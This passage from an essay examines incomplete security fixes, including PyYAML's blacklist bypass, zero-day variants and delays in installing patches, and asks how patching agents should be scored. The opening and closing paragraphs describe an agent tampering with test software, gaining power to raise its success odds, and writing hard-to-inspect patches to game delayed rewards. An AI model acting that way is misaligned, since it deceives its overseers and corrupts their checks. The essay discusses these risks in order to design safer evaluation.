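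A timer doesn't discourage harmful plans that work quickly, either, such as tampering with the test software, which might take two minutes. Other people's plans may also extend past the deadline, as when Bob writes a misleading bug report so that the agent's patch will let him in later. And a trained model may not have learned the objective its developers intended, including the time limit. davidad treats that as a separate problem and does not rely on the timer alone. He would also cap the score at a fixed probability of success, such as 98%, because a system can always raise its chances slightly by gaining more power.

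### Official fixes that were incomplete

PyYAML is a Python library for reading YAML, a text format often used for configuration files. A YAML file can contain tags that make PyYAML construct Python objects, so a malicious file might be able to run code. In 2020 Riccardo Schirone reported that files could make PyYAML's FullLoader component run arbitrary commands. He also supplied a patch, which PyYAML released in version 5.3.1.

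The patch was a blacklist of properties that a file could not set while constructing an object. Red Hat's *CVE-2020-14343 PyYAML* (2020) records on 24 July 2020 that the blacklist was insufficient, and later explains that an attacker could bypass it by carefully nesting objects. NIST's *CVE-2020-14343 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes the second vulnerability to the incomplete fix for the first.

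Davis (2021), in *[ANN] PyYAML-5.4 Released*, announced the next patch on 19 January, 179 days after Red Hat's report. The patch removed three tags from FullLoader. Red Hat's own update for its Enterprise Linux 8 system took 340 days.

The blacklist failed because of a bypass that already existed on the day of release, not because of a later change. Loading ordinary files for six months would not have exposed the bypass, but an hour of trying nested objects might have.

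The blacklist would pass a test that required unchanged output on harmless files, but the more thorough repair would fail it. In version 5.4, FullLoader no longer loads harmless files that use any of the removed tags, so their users have to choose a different loader. The maintainers had to decide that FullLoader should not support those tags at all, which is a decision about what the program is for.

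A flaw's severity also depends on the threat model. The second flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, but Red Hat rated its impact moderate because PyYAML provides a separate function, safe_load, for files from untrusted sources.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mention two similar cases in *VulnRepairEval*. An incomplete fix in the image library Pillow left a buffer overflow in the code that reads TIFF files, and one in the web framework Django still let attackers tie up the server with text that takes very long to match against a pattern. Yet their benchmark counts a repair as successful if the original exploit fails, and PyYAML's blacklist would presumably pass that test.

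Incomplete fixes often come from small oversights. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) describes a flaw whose complete fix came 18 days after the first and changed a count to an unsigned integer. A signed count can be negative, and a negative number passes any check that sets only an upper limit. In another case, the first patch introduced a new vulnerability, and the developers had to correct that patch's validation logic in a second one.

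It is hard to say how common such failures are. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) reports a scan of the patches for 1,615 Linux kernel vulnerabilities that found two more incomplete fixes. The true rate may be higher than the 0.1% this implies, because the method appears to look for places where developers failed to repeat a known fix and could easily miss something like the PyYAML bypass. Maintainers had already corrected one of the two in an ordinary bug fix without giving it a new CVE identifier, so public records also undercount these failures. Trail of Bits found a far higher rate, 12.5%, among its clients' first fixes.

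### Attackers return to patched flaws

Google's Project Zero team studies zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is available. Stone (2022) found that at least 9 of the 18 zero-days detected in the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that developers had already patched. For all of 2022, Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counted 17 variants among 41 zero-days, or 41%, up from 25% in 2020. Part of the increase may come from defenders getting better at recognising variants.

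These are shares of known attacks, so they don't measure how many patches fail. Even if nearly all patches worked, attackers would concentrate on the few that didn't.

Stone describes two ways that patches failed. For one Windows flaw and one Chromium flaw, the patch blocked the path taken by the known exploit, but attackers reached the same fault by another path. In the browser engine WebKit, developers fixed a flaw in 2013, but a change in 2016 undid the fix, and attackers were exploiting the flaw by 2022. Testing the 2013 patch more thoroughly could not have revealed this problem, although a regression test might have caught it in 2016.

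The 41% figure seems to have no recent equivalent. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025 but did not report what share were variants. In a prominent recent case, Microsoft patched two flaws in its SharePoint server software in its regular July 2025 update. Less than two weeks later, on 19 July, it published *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025), and more updates followed within days. Microsoft said these had "more robust protections" than the earlier ones (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). According to CyberScoop, the two original flaws and their two variants were among the ten most targeted vulnerabilities of the year, and attackers initially used the four to compromise more than 400 organisations. That total covers all four flaws, so it overstates the harm from the incomplete patches alone.

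### A patch protects nobody until someone installs it

In June 2022, the Project Zero researcher Jann Horn began examining the driver for Mali, a graphics processor in many Android phones, and found five exploitable flaws within three weeks. The chip designer ARM fixed them in July and August. Project Zero waited another 30 days and then published the details. In November, Beer (2022) reported that all of the team's test devices with a Mali processor were still vulnerable, because the phone makers had not passed on ARM's patches.

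Attackers exploited a similar delay with another Mali flaw. According to Google, ARM released a fix in October 2022, researchers found attackers using the flaw in November, and Android did not include the fix until April 2023.

Publishing a patch can increase the danger for people who haven't installed it, because the patch shows attackers where the flaw is. An Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), mentions a Google report that attackers use language models to reverse-engineer patches and exploit the flaws they reveal. SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet attacks, says fast, nearly complete patching is the exception. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) found that about 29% of the 884 vulnerabilities first seen under attack in 2025 had been exploited on or before the day their CVE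 was published.

These are good reasons to install patches quickly, but haste can make a system unavailable. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026), an opinion piece, points out that Microsoft's November 2026 security release addressed 1,235 vulnerabilities, compared with 63 a year earlier. Staff may break the system if they install a fix before testing it properly, but the system stays exposed while they test.

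That month several large organisations had outages within a week, and security patching may have caused at least one of them. After a classified network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) went down, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that patching in response to October's PHP alert had left some systems unable to restart. The NSA said only that the outage happened during scheduled maintenance.

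The other outages are weaker evidence. Microsoft partly blamed a "latent defect" in a network fix it began deploying in the summer, but did not say what the fix was for, the Los Angeles Times reports. The US aviation authority's failure, which grounded flights nationwide, started with a router a contractor had installed, according to Observer. The US government and several of the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the outages, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) quotes a security specialist who warned that timing alone does not establish a common cause.

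### The repair process as a goal

The repair process is also a system with states and traces. Its state includes the list of confirmed flaws, the current code and the version on each machine. One natural goal for it is that every confirmed flaw is eventually fixed:

G (confirmed(v) → F fixed(v))

Here v is any flaw, G means "at every moment" as before, and F means "now or at some later moment". The formula is a liveness property, and a process can satisfy it while becoming useless. Suppose a company confirms ten flaws a week and fixes eight, always taking the oldest first. Every flaw eventually gets fixed, but the queue grows by two a week. A flaw confirmed at the end of the first year is number 520. The company fixes it 520/8 = 65 weeks after the start, so the flaw waits 13 weeks, or 91 days. One confirmed a year later waits twice as long.

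A 90-day deadline turns the goal into a safety property, which this company violates soon after its first year. But a deadline that requires only some fix within 90 days would still permit what happened to WebKit, whose developers fixed the flaw and then brought it back. If c(v) is the time when someone confirms the flaw, a stricter goal is:

fixed(v, t) for every t ≥ c(v) + 90 days

The flaw must be gone by day 90 and stay gone. This is still a safety property, because a single later day with the flaw present violates it. However, if nobody notices a bypass, the company's records will show that it met the goal.

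The result also depends on when a flaw counts as fixed. ARM promptly patched the five flaws Horn reported, but the phones Beer tested were still vulnerable well over 90 days after the reports. AIxCC stopped timing when a patch was submitted, so it would have counted these flaws as fixed once ARM had patched them. Phone owners aren't protected until the patch is installed, so the timing should run until then.

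Deadlines can also encourage people to close findings without fixing them. Android's security team labelled the Mali flaw that attackers later exploited "Won't Fix" in August 2022, a month after receiving the report, because it considered the flaw device-specific. A process that measured only time to closure would have counted this as a success. The goal should therefore count a dismissed flaw as unfixed unless someone shows that it doesn't violate the owner's policy. Tight deadlines may also favour quick blacklists over thorough repairs. Google acknowledges that protecting users quickly can conflict with making a patch comprehensive.

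### Bringing later outcomes into an early verdict

Some flaws that cause later failures are already in the code when the agent finishes, so better testing can expose them early. Stone recommends finding the root cause, searching for similar flaws elsewhere and checking whether the patch covers them all. An agent can do much of this by generating variants of the original attack. For PyYAML, though, a tool that changed random bytes in the original file might never produce a valid file with suitably nested objects. The tool would need to account for the YAML format and how PyYAML constructs objects.

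Fuzzing the patched program can reveal crashes that the patch introduced, but it would probably miss the connection leak. Even if a fuzzer runs for a day, it usually restarts the program often, so each run of the program is short.

Human reviewers can consider how a change will affect the project later, but their verdicts vary. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of such reviews in March 2026. Four active maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%.

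Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. Some changes didn't fix the bug or broke other code, while others were badly written, which might make the project harder to maintain. The study covered ordinary bug fixes, its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models couldn't revise their work after a review, so its figure is a poor estimate of how often maintainers would reject security patches by current agents. The study still shows that tests and maintainers often disagree, and given the 68%, one person's approval is probably a noisy check.

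Staged release means installing a patch on a few machines first, then on more if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a patch makes a server crash about once in 1,000 days of use. A two-day trial on 50 servers has about a 10% chance of showing a crash, while a three-day trial on 1,000 servers has about a 95% chance. Staged release works well for failures that occur in ordinary use. It is less useful for failures that require a rare combination of conditions. Microsoft's defect, for example, caused its outage months after deployment began. A trial is also unlikely to reveal a bypass unless an attacker tries one while it is running. During the trial, machines without the patch remain vulnerable to a flaw that the patch has made public.

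Delayed scoring keeps a verdict provisional and revises it if someone later reverts the patch, reopens the finding or reports a variant. The right delay is hard to choose. Thirty days would have been long enough to include the SharePoint variants, but WebKit's fix lasted three years before a change undid it. A patch may also have a clean record only because nobody looked for further problems.

Rewarding agents based on late results can also weaken the argument for time-limited objectives. An agent rewarded for having no reopened findings after 90 days has a reason to influence what happens in those 90 days, for instance by writing patches that are hard to inspect. Developers can avoid this incentive by using late results to improve the early checks instead. Suppose 30 of 200 accepted patches fail within a year, and testing generated variants would have caught 24 of them. The developers should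 then add that test to the early checks, provided it rejects few of the 170 patches that held up.
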